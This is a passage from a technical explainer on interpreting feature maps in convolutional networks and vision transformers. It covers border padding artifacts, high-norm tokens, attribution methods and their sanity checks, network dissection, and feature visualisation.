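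A bright cell is still usually a good first guess at where a feature is in the image. Long and colleagues replaced every 16 by 16 patch of a photograph with an average of the patches that had the most similar features, taken from a database of at least a million patches per layer. The tyres of a bicycle and the face of a cat reappeared in the right places, although the features came from layers with receptive fields at least 99 pixels wide. Long and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to name marked points on objects, such as a cat's nose. Features from conv4 gave 56% accuracy, while the best version of SIFT, a hand-designed image descriptor, gave 51%. In many cases the responses peaked closer to the marked point than the 16-pixel spacing between cells would suggest.

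Some methods change how the heat map is enlarged. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) spreads each activation over the picture in the shape of its effective receptive field. Nearby cells then affect a pixel most and distant cells still affect it slightly, whereas in ordinary interpolation distant cells have no effect. The resulting heat map shows location more accurately but is no sharper. *FeatUp* (2024) instead increases the resolution of the features before computing a class activation map, which is the sum of the last layer's maps, each multiplied by its class weight. In a vision transformer, it increases the resolution from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224, because ordinary class activation maps can't resolve small objects.

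Finer maps would not fix every location error. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the picture. Most methods based on class activation maps can mark a region as important even when the network cannot use it, and in these experiments the lower part received positive scores.

### False responses at the borders

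Zero padding can distort the activations along the edges of a map, as the earlier example with a filter of ones showed, and the effect adds up over the layers of a deep network. In ResNet-50, the picture fills about a fifth of the 483-by-483-pixel field of each position in the final map, and the rest is padding.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, investigated a traffic light detector that found a small, clearly visible light in one frame of a driving video but missed it in the next, after the light had moved only slightly up or down. They gave the network an input of zeros, so that nothing in a scene could cause a response, and averaged the maps in each layer. In the second layer, the average map was uniform except for a border one position wide. The border effects thickened in deeper layers, and from about the eighth layer they spread inwards as lines.

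The detector scores a 45 by 80 grid of positions using 512 maps. The lines raised the "background" score and lowered the "traffic light" score in a band near the top of the picture. A light inside the band scored 7%, and shifting the picture up or down raised its score again. When the researchers replaced the zeros with mirrored copies of the border values, the network could detect lights inside the band, and the scores became nearly constant across the picture.

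Strides can make the padding uneven. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter with stride 2 and one position of padding slides over a map that is 112 positions wide. It starts on the left padding, but its last step covers the final three real positions, so it never reaches the right padding. A 224-pixel input causes this imbalance at every layer that halves the map in ResNet and MobileNet, and some of the filters near those layers become lopsided during training. A 225-pixel input avoids the imbalance, and with that size, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.30 to 0.61 percentage points in all five retrained networks (in ResNet-50, from 75.65% to 76.01%). The larger input also enlarges ResNet's final maps from 7 by 7 to 8 by 8, so the extra positions may account for part of the gain.

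Border errors affect a map's strength as well as its picture, because global average pooling weights all positions equally and 24 of the 49 positions in a 7 by 7 map are on the edge. Alsallakh and colleagues note that these errors harm the detection of small objects more than ImageNet classification, because the object in an ImageNet photograph is usually away from the edges.

### Vision transformers and high-norm tokens

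A vision transformer divides the picture into squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. One unit's values across all the tokens form its feature map. In every layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mix of the other tokens to each token. One layer of attention is enough for a token to depend on the whole picture, so the recursion for convolutional networks doesn't apply. Most vision transformers also have a class token, which doesn't correspond to any square and collects information for the classification.

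A token therefore need not describe its own square. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied the norm of each output token, which is its length as a vector and a measure of its overall activation strength. In the largest version of DINOv2, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. The paper puts the norm of these outliers at roughly ten times that of the others. They appeared mostly on squares that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training.

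To find out what these tokens contain, the researchers trained simple linear models on single tokens:

| Predicted from one token | Normal token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the picture (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Its square's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft model (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Car model (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

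A high-norm token contains less information about its own square than an ordinary token does, but more about the whole picture. This second difference is small for ImageNet categories and very large for aircraft and cars. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large transformers trained for long enough use redundant background tokens to store information about the whole picture.

They tested this idea by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any square of the picture. In the three kinds of transformer that they retrained, the outliers disappeared from the picture's squares. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. On one benchmark, a method that finds objects without labels improved from 35.3 to 55.4 when it used DINOv2's features, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures and captions.

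Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to individual neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the outliers appear in layer 6, after the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, fewer than 10 neurons in that layer had consistently high activations on the outliers. For a small set of such neurons from the early layers, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a square of their choice and set its other activations to zero, which moved the outlier to that square. Changing randomly selected neurons had little effect.

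This experiment shows that high-norm tokens are a poor guide to location, since the researchers could put one anywhere without changing a pixel. The tokens still matter for the prediction, because ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20% when the researchers set the neurons to zero everywhere. Moving the outliers into one extra, untrained token removed them from the image tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.3% for DINOv2 and 77.5%, up from 77.4%, for OpenCLIP. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that other tokens take over the role when the original high-norm tokens are masked, so deleting the visible outliers may produce new ones.

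Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on more models and reproduced the main findings. In the largest DINOv2, a linear model predicted a token's position correctly for 45.5% of normal tokens and 7.6% of high-norm ones, and it predicted the ImageNet category for 50.0% and 68.3%. Outliers also appeared in several models with fewer than 300 million parameters, as Darcet and colleagues had already found in medium-sized versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. The reproduction counted the top 2% of tokens in each model as outliers, so it selected some even in the small DINOv2, which has no clear outliers. The two groups differed little on ImageNet categories in that model, at 55.6% and 57.0%.

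Transformers that shrink their grid of tokens from stage to stage behaved differently. In Swin-S, which computes attention within small windows rather than across all tokens at once, high-norm tokens gave slightly better ImageNet accuracy than normal ones (76.2% against 74.1%). In PVT-b2, they gave worse accuracy (63.5% against 69.3%), but their positions were predictable 100% of the time. Perfect prediction would be easy if these tokens always fell in the same few places, whatever the image showed. It is still unknown why training produces high-norm tokens.

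## Finding the parts of one picture that caused a map's response

Researchers use four main methods to find which parts of a photograph caused a feature map's response. They enlarge the map and keep its brightest areas, cover parts of the picture and record how the response changes, work backwards through the network from the response to the pixels, or search for the smallest region that keeps the response high. These methods can give different results for the same response because a region can be enough to produce it without being necessary. A more basic fault of some backward methods is that, on ordinary photographs, the images they produce barely change when researchers replace the network's learned weights with random ones.

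### Choosing the number to explain

Attribution explains a single number, but each final map in ResNet-50 has 49 activations. That number is usually the map's peak, its strength, or the activation at one chosen position.

Suppose that in the photograph of the bicycle against the house, a map has an activation of 6 at the front wheel, 5 at the rear wheel and zero elsewhere, and that each activation depends only on its own wheel. Covering the rear wheel leaves the peak at 6 but lowers the map's strength from 0.22 to 0.12. Covering the front wheel lowers the peak only to 5, because the rear wheel's activation becomes the new peak. To find what caused the response at the front wheel, a researcher has to track the activation at that position, which falls from 6 to 0 when the front wheel is covered.

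Map strength is the natural target for explaining a prediction, because the last layer receives only each map's average. A single position is a better target for finding out what the map detected there.

The target can also be the value before or after ReLU. Explaining why a map did not respond requires the value before ReLU, because an activation that ReLU has set to zero usually stays at zero when the picture changes slightly.

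### Enlarging the map and keeping the strongest part

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, apply this method to a network whose last convolutional layer produces 512 maps of 14 by 14 positions. They resize the photograph and the chosen map to 120 by 120 pixels, set each value in the enlarged map to one if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise, and multiply the photograph by the result. Only the area where the map is strongly active stays visible. In their example photograph of a car, that area is a wheel.

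Users of their system adjust the threshold by hand, and lowering it uncovers more of the picture. A threshold relative to each picture, such as half the map's peak, always highlights something, even when the map hardly responds. Setting one threshold per unit over a whole dataset avoids this, for example by using the value that only 1% of the unit's activations exceed. On a map with 196 positions, that leaves about two positions per picture on average. Many pictures will then have no highlighted region because the unit did not respond strongly to them.

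Li and colleagues chose this method over covering parts of the picture because running the picture through the network once (a forward pass) produces every map. But the method only shows where a map is active. The pixels that caused the activity can be more than a cell away, and in a vision transformer a high-norm token may have little to do with the square of the picture at its position.

### Covering parts of the picture

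Occlusion directly tests whether part of a picture causes a map's response. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the total activity of the strongest map in the fifth layer and the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian dog with a ball, the strongest map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face lowered the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian", and the prediction changed to "tennis ball".

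In the other two examples, the strongest map and the classifier depended on different parts of the picture. For a car, the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. So even the strongest map in a layer may not explain the prediction, though three pictures are too few to show how often this happens.

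The network may respond to the edges of a grey square. Zhou and colleagues therefore used patches of random pixels, which are less likely to introduce a new pattern, as Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Grün and colleagues also found that the colour of the covering box affects which areas appear important.

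Zhou and colleagues made the patches 11 by 11 pixels and moved them three pixels at a time. On a picture 224 pixels wide, this gives 72 positions in each direction, or 5,184 altered copies. The changes in the unit's activation across these copies form a map. To measure a unit's field across pictures, they centred each map on the unit's most active position and averaged the results. The unshifted map is the right one for a single picture.

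A large drop means that the response depended on the covered pixels, given everything else in the picture. A small drop is harder to interpret. An 11 by 11 patch covers about 0.24% of a 224 by 224 picture, so it may hide a few spokes and leave the wheel recognisable. A larger patch can hide the whole wheel but locates the cause less precisely. If two regions can each produce the response alone, covering only one of them changes nothing. Covering both would reveal this, but testing every pair of the 5,184 patch positions would take about 13.4 million forward passes.

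Covering part of the picture can also raise the activation, either because the patch hid something that suppressed the unit or because the patch contained something the unit responds to. A patch can't hide a pattern that isn't in the picture, so attribution on one image usually misses cases where a unit responds to the absence of a pattern.

### Following the response back to the pixels

Occlusion doesn't require the network's weights, but backward methods use them to work back from the target to the pixels. The simplest backward method computes the gradient, which measures how much the target would change if a given pixel changed slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every pixel.

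For the 3 by 3 vertical-edge filter described earlier, the gradient equals the filter's weights, −1, 0 and 1 in each row, whatever the picture contains. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the picture because the picture determines which ReLUs are active, but it still measures how sensitive the response is to each pixel, not how much of the response that pixel accounts for.

Zeiler and Fergus used a different backward pass, the deconvnet. To examine one activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and send the result back towards the pixels:

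1. At a max pooling layer, the deconvnet returns each value to the position where the forward pass found the maximum, and fills the other positions with zeros.
2. It applies ReLU, so that only positive values continue.
3. It applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

A deconvnet image resembles a small piece of the photograph with certain structures emphasised. The patches that most activated one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common, but their deconvnet images showed grass in the background of each.

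According to the derivation in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the deconvnet computes the gradient of the chosen activation at every step except ReLU. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the deconvnet's treatment of ReLU with the gradient's to create a third method, guided backpropagation. The table shows what each method passes back through one ReLU.

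| Value entering ReLU in the forward pass | Signal arriving from above in the backward pass | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to single units in a network without max pooling. It gave sharp images of the patches that activated each unit most. The deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for the network's higher layers because it had no recorded maxima to use.

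Guided backpropagation produces sharp images, but it deletes negative signals in the backward pass, which belong to units that lower the target. For the unit that responds to setter fur but not to a spaniel's snout, the gradient for the snout map is −1. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both set this gradient to zero, so the final image omits the snout even though it reduced the response.

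Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input picture whichever class score it starts from.

This happens because, at each patch of the picture, guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that responded, which are those that match the patch to some degree. When many random filters are averaged, the matching parts add up and everything else cancels, so the average looks like the patch. Together, these averages make up the picture. The ordinary gradient also keeps the filters that responded, but it multiplies them by weights that are as often negative as positive, so in a random network the sum is noise. The deconvnet also gives noise unless the network has max pooling, which makes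 it behave much like guided backpropagation.

Nie and colleagues also computed images for a picture of a tabby cat in a trained VGG-16. The gradient changed greatly from one class score to another, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation images hardly changed. These results concern class scores, but the score of a feature map position passes through the same kinds of layers, so guided backpropagation could similarly redraw whatever lies within that position's receptive field. A clear image of a wheel would then be weak evidence that the map responded to the wheel.

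### Dividing the response into shares

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients also uses a baseline, a picture that stands for the absence of any content, often a black one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, which for pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

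where $F$ is the target, $x$ is the picture and $\bar{x}$ is the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the baseline gradually turns into the picture. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In practice, software uses a fixed number of steps, and 50 steps take 50 forward and backward passes.

The shares add up because of how a function changes along a path. At each step, the change in $F$ is the sum over all pixels of the gradient times the pixel's change. Adding up these changes from start to finish gives

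$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,d\alpha = F(x) - F(\bar{x})$$

Adebayo and colleagues describe the shares as adding up to the output, which is true when the response to the baseline is zero. A map with a positive bias may respond to a black baseline picture, and the shares then add up to the difference between the map's response to the original picture and its response to the baseline.

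The choice of baseline can completely change how the response is divided across the picture, even when the total stays the same. The vertical-edge filter gives a response of 3.0 to the sharp vertical edge, which has columns of 0, 0.5 and 1. It gives zero for uniform black, grey and white pictures, so the shares sum to 3.0 with any of them as the baseline.

| Method | Each dark pixel on the left | Each middle pixel | Each bright pixel on the right |
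|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, grey baseline (0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a share of zero because it doesn't change along the path. If a map responds to bicycle wheels partly because the tyres are black, the method misses the tyres' contribution. Running it with two or three baselines shows which parts of the result depend on the baseline.

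Relevance propagation also divides up the response, but layer by layer. In its basic form, each unit splits its relevance among its inputs in proportion to activation times weight. In the setter-fur example, the fur map gets a relevance of 3 and the snout map −2, which add up to the response of 1. Repeating this step down to the first layer gives each pixel a value in a single backward pass. Unlike guided backpropagation, this method keeps the snout's negative effect. Concept relevance propagation starts from a class score and keeps only the relevance that passes through a chosen map, so it shows which pixels affected the score through that map.

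In a ReLU network without biases, one form of relevance propagation gives the same result as gradient times input, according to work that Adebayo and colleagues cite. Integrated gradients with a black baseline does too, because brightening a picture by some factor in such a network multiplies every activation by the same factor, so the gradient stays the same all the way from the black baseline to the picture. The methods therefore differ mainly when a network has biases, as most do.

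### Searching for the smallest sufficient region

Occlusion tests patches of a fixed size and shape. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, let an optimiser choose the shape. A mask marks the pixels to keep, and the method blurs the rest. For a given area, such as 10% of the picture, the optimiser looks for the mask that gives the highest response:

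$$m_a = \underset{m\,:\,\text{area}(m)=a}{\arg\max}\;\Phi(m \otimes x)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the target and $m \otimes x$ is the partly blurred picture. The researchers repeat the search for six areas from 5% to 80% and choose the smallest whose response reaches a set level, such as the response to the whole picture. They can also search for the region whose blurring lowers the response most.

The method allows only smooth masks because earlier work found that an unrestricted search usually produces contrived patterns that exploit quirks of the network. That work also combined response, area and smoothness in a single weighted formula, so the resulting mask depended on weights that had no clear meaning. Fixing the area removes this problem, but each mask takes 1,600 optimisation steps, or 9,600 for six areas.

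Keeping only the best 15% of a porcupine photograph gave a higher class score than the whole photograph. Blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. In 98.45% of cases across the ImageNet validation images, the score rose steadily as the kept area grew, until it matched the original score.

The target can be any activation in the network, but these results are for class scores. Fong and colleagues also masked feature maps instead of pixels. In a GoogLeNet layer with 528 maps, they looked for the smallest set that preserved the class score when the rest were set to zero. Twenty-five maps were enough for a photograph of a Leonberg dog, and ten for an Ibizan hound. This identifies which maps suffice for a class, not which pixels drove a map. It doesn't show that the other maps were inactive, or that no other set of the same size would work.

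### Two eyes and one response

Consider a unit that detects eyes and reaches its maximum as soon as it has found one. Its response is

$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\ a + b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ measure how visible the left and right eyes are. In a photograph where both are fully visible, $a = b = 1$ and the response is 1.

| Method | Left eye | Right eye |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one eye at a time | 0 | 0 |
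| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest region that keeps the response at 1 | either eye alone | either eye alone |

Hiding the left eye leaves the response at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and the same is true of the right eye, so neither is necessary while the other is visible. The gradient is zero because $a + b = 2$ is well above 1, where the response stops rising, so a slight change to either eye has no effect. Integrated gradients fades both eyes in together from zero. The gradient for each eye is 1 until they are half visible, when $a + b$ reaches 1, and 0 after that. Each eye's average gradient is therefore 0.5, and the two shares sum to the full response of 1.

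Every row is correct, but each measures something different. Despite the zeros in the first row, the eyes do affect the response, since hiding both at once lowers it to 0. The shares of 0.5 don't mean that hiding one eye would halve the response. If the baseline instead had the right eye visible and the left eye hidden, integrated gradients would give the left eye 0, the same value as hiding it alone. A search for the smallest region would keep one eye and could leave out the other, and the choice might depend on tiny differences between them.

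Guided backpropagation can give different results for networks that behave identically. A network can compute this response as $\text{ReLU}(a+b) - \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ or as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, and the two formulas agree for every possible visibility of the eyes. With the first formula, guided backpropagation deletes the negative signal from the second ReLU and gives each eye 1. With the second, it gives each eye 0.

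### Testing the methods against random networks

An attribution map can look convincing because it outlines the main object in a photograph, but an edge detector can do that without using the network. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared each new attribution map with the original. In the other, they trained a second network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared its attribution maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method depends on what the network has learned, its maps should differ clearly in both tests.

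The gradient and GradCAM both passed the weight test. GradCAM uses the gradient of the class score to highlight areas of the last convolutional layer's maps. Guided backpropagation failed because its images did not change, however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by GradCAM, also failed.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a junco, a small bird, stayed visible in a photograph after the researchers randomised several blocks of an Inception v3 network. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their shares also stayed similar. When the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, so an analyst who displays only absolute values misses this change. Multiplying by the input explains much of the similarity, because the pixel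 values shape the result even when the gradient is random. In the handwritten digits of MNIST, the background is zero, so every background pixel gets a share of zero and the digit's shape appears whatever the network has learned.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures could cause these failures. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good method might highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. ImageNet photographs also often have a single centred object. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct region was known and differed from the region a method would highlight for a random network.

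In one task, two small ImageNet pictures appeared side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and a network had to name the one from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted both pictures for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, a network had to detect whether half of a digit was missing. Guided backpropagation images for the trained network differed clearly from those for the random network, even on complete digits.

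This shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights. But the evidence is mostly example images, and the method still fails on ordinary photographs, where people use it most. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart, since both pass when the task is suitable. They do not claim that guided backpropagation is reliable.

Later work has kept the test but relied on it less. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the methods that leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to random weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check, because of published shortcomings in randomising a network from the top down. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM, one of the original measures of image similarity, and compares pixel rankings and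 edge directions instead. It also describes a case in which low similarity is uninformative. The output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on which groups of pixels were hidden, so two methods based on hiding pixels gave blank maps, which were scored as zero similarity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a particular task.

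*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other interpretability methods. It proposes a statistical test that compares any finding about a trained network with the same analysis of a randomised one. In experiments that predict information from a network's activations, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Those experiments did not involve attribution maps.

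Fong and colleagues ran the weight test on their masks in VGG16, and the masks changed markedly as they randomised more layers. They also used the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of an attribution map falls on the labelled object. On the PASCAL VOC photographs with VGG16, the masks scored 88.7%, compared with 86.6% for GradCAM, 76.3% for the gradient and 75.9% for guided backpropagation. With ResNet-50, GradCAM scored 90.4% and the masks 86.3%. Guided backpropagation scored about as well as the gradient even though its images barely depend on the class, so a good score is weak evidence that a method shows what the network's output depends on. A feature map can also respond to something outside the labelled object, and a correct attribution would then score lower.

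Most of these results concern class scores, and the weight test must be changed to apply to a feature map. Randomising the layers above the map cannot affect its activations or their gradients, so a method aimed at the map alone would give the same result and appear to fail. The test must start by randomising the map's own filter and continue down to the first layer. Another useful check is to aim the method at different maps in the same layer and compare the results. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some backward methods barely distinguish between neurons, and such a method cannot show what caused a particular map's response.

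### Which method to use

The choice depends on the question. The costs in the table are for one target in one picture.

| Question | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the map active? | Enlarged map with a threshold set over a dataset | 1 forward pass |
| Which small areas does the response depend on, given the rest of the picture? | Occlusion with random patches | About 5,000 forward passes |
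| Which slight changes to the pixels would alter the response? | Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| How does the difference from a blank picture divide among the pixels? | Integrated gradients with several baselines | About 50 forward and backward passes per baseline |
| Which region is enough to produce the response? | Optimised mask | 1,600 steps per area |
| Which pixels affected a class through this map? | Concept relevance propagation | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

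Enlarging the map takes little computation and helps find a position worth studying in the bicycle photograph. If the enlarged map highlights the front wheel, covering the whole wheel tests whether the response at that position depends on it, and blurring everything except the wheel tests whether the wheel is enough. Repeating both tests with a different filling or a stronger blur helps rule out a response to the alteration itself. If covering the wheel has no effect but keeping only the wheel preserves the response, something else in the picture, perhaps a round window, can also produce it. Guided backpropagation and deconvnet images can suggest what to cover, but the response after covering it is better evidence.

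## Identifying what a map responds to across many pictures

Attribution explains one response in one photograph, whereas a claim such as "this unit detects aeroplanes" is about all photographs. It combines claims about precision (when the unit responds strongly, the picture usually contains an aeroplane) and recall (when a picture contains an aeroplane, the unit usually responds). Most of the evidence comes from the few pictures that activate a unit most, so it supports the claim about precision better.

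People who have studied those pictures can usually tell which of two new photographs will activate the unit more if one activates it very strongly and the other hardly at all. Their accuracy drops sharply when the activations are less extreme. Some units also respond to several unrelated things, so a single label describes only part of what they do.

### Naming a unit from its strongest pictures

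Researchers usually start by running a large collection of pictures through the network and ranking them by the map's activation. If the top nine all show aeroplanes, they probably also share sky, runways and bare metal, and the map could be responding to the aeroplanes or any of these. Showing only the part of each picture where the map exceeds a threshold helps to narrow this down.

Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers name units in their Places and ImageNet networks. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 pictures that activated it most, each cut down to the active region. The worker wrote down the theme the pictures shared, marked those that didn't fit, and put the theme in one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. Workers used their own words because a fixed list might have hidden unexpected themes. The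 researchers also mixed in three pictures with strongly negative scores, and a worker could submit an answer only after marking all three as not fitting.

A unit's precision is the share of its 60 pictures that fitted the theme. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a precision above 75%. Among these, units for simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and units for objects and scenes in the later ones. In pool5, the last layer examined this way, the Places network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each for a different type of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs.

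To find out why the units detected these objects and not others, the researchers used 8,220 scene photographs in which people had labelled the objects. The number of Places units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in the photographs, and 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling scene categories apart. Training therefore seems to produce units for objects that separate the categories more than for objects that are merely common. However, 115 of the Places network's 256 pool5 units did not detect objects.

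The precision figures depend on the themes workers chose. A loose theme such as "furniture" fits more pictures than "desk lamp", so a vague label can have a higher precision than an exact one. The figures also cover only each unit's strongest activations. In a pool of 200,000 pictures, the number Zhou and colleagues used to measure receptive fields, 60 pictures are the top 0.03%. Hundreds of lamps elsewhere in the pool could leave a "lamp unit" inactive without changing its precision.

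### Network dissection

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the crowd workers with a fixed list of concepts and a score. They call the method network dissection, and they applied it to a VGG-16 network trained on Places365:

1. They run photographs that the network has not trained on through it and enlarge each map to the size of the picture.
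2. For each unit, they find the threshold that 1% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all pictures. The positions above the threshold are the unit's active region.
3. A separate segmentation network, which labels the individual pixels of a picture, marks where each of 1,825 concepts appears.
4. They compare every unit's active region with every concept's region and label the unit with the concept that matches best.

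The score for the match is the intersection over union, or IoU. For unit $u$ and concept $c$,

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\big[\,s_c(x,p) \text{ and } a_u(x,p) > t_u\,\big]}{P\big[\,s_c(x,p) \text{ or } a_u(x,p) > t_u\,\big]}$$

where $a_u(x,p)$ is the unit's activation at position $p$ of picture $x$, $t_u$ is its threshold, and $s_c(x,p)$ is true where the segmentation network finds the concept. The probabilities are shares of all positions in all pictures. The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap.

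Suppose there are 100,000 positions, and the threshold is set so that the unit is active at 1% of them, or 1,000. Aeroplanes cover 600 positions, and the unit is active at 132 of those. The union is 1,000 + 600 − 132 = 1,468 positions, so the IoU is 132 / 1,468, or about 9%.

The 1% rule also limits the score. If sky covers 10% of all positions, a unit that is active only on sky can't score above 10%, because its active region is a tenth of the size of the sky. A concept that covers 0.1% of positions has the same limit, because it is a tenth of the size of the active region. Only a concept that covers about 1% of positions can come close to 100%. Bau and colleagues count a match from 4% upwards, which is therefore less lenient than it looks. The limits also mean that scores for concepts of very different sizes aren't comparable.

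The concept list contains 335 object classes, 1,452 object parts, 25 materials and 11 colours (these add up to 1,823, two short of the stated total). The parts include 1,340 halves, made by dividing each object class into top, bottom, left and right. The segmentation network is not very accurate, with an average IoU of 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. If it misses a lamp, a unit that correctly responds to the lamp loses part of its score.

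The table gives the number of different concepts that at least one unit matched in two of the network's last three convolutional layers.

| Type of concept | conv5_1 | conv5_3 (last convolutional layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes | 28 | 51 |
| Object parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 70 | 93 |

Of the 13 convolutional layers, conv5_3 had the most object classes and conv5_1 had the most parts. Several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", matched more than one of the 512 units in conv5_3, so the 93 concepts don't correspond to exactly 93 units.

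Unit 150 in conv5_3 matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although Places365 has no aeroplane label. Five of its scene categories, such as "runway" and "hangar", involve aviation, but their photographs don't always contain an aeroplane. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, which has two aeroplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They classified a picture as an aeroplane if the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4, which gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on aeroplane pictures and on all other pictures, so guessing would give 50%.

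This result is good evidence that unit 150 responds to aeroplanes in general, because it comes from a different collection of photographs. It is weaker evidence that a strong response means an aeroplane. ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures include 100 aeroplanes. If the rule were right 85.6% of the time on both groups, it would pick out about 86 aeroplanes and about 7,200 other pictures, so only about one in 85 of its picks would show an aeroplane. The actual error rates may differ between the two groups, and a higher threshold would pick out fewer other pictures but miss more aeroplanes. A match also does not show that the network uses the unit to classify scenes. Researchers test that by removing the unit.

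### Synthesising a picture for a unit

A photograph that contains a dog's eye nearly always contains the rest of its face, so top-ranked photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah and others, describes how an optimiser can create a picture for the unit instead. It starts from random noise, uses the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activation, and repeats. In general form, the result is

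$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\;\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} a_u(x,p) \;-\; R(x)\right)$$

where the sum divided by $N$, the number of positions, is the map's strength, and $R$ is a penalty on unnatural pictures.

Without any restriction, the optimiser produces fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. The article traces them partly to strides and pooling, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also weakens real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. Researchers can also restrict the optimiser to pictures that resemble real ones, using a second network trained on photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which details come from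 the unit and which from the second network.

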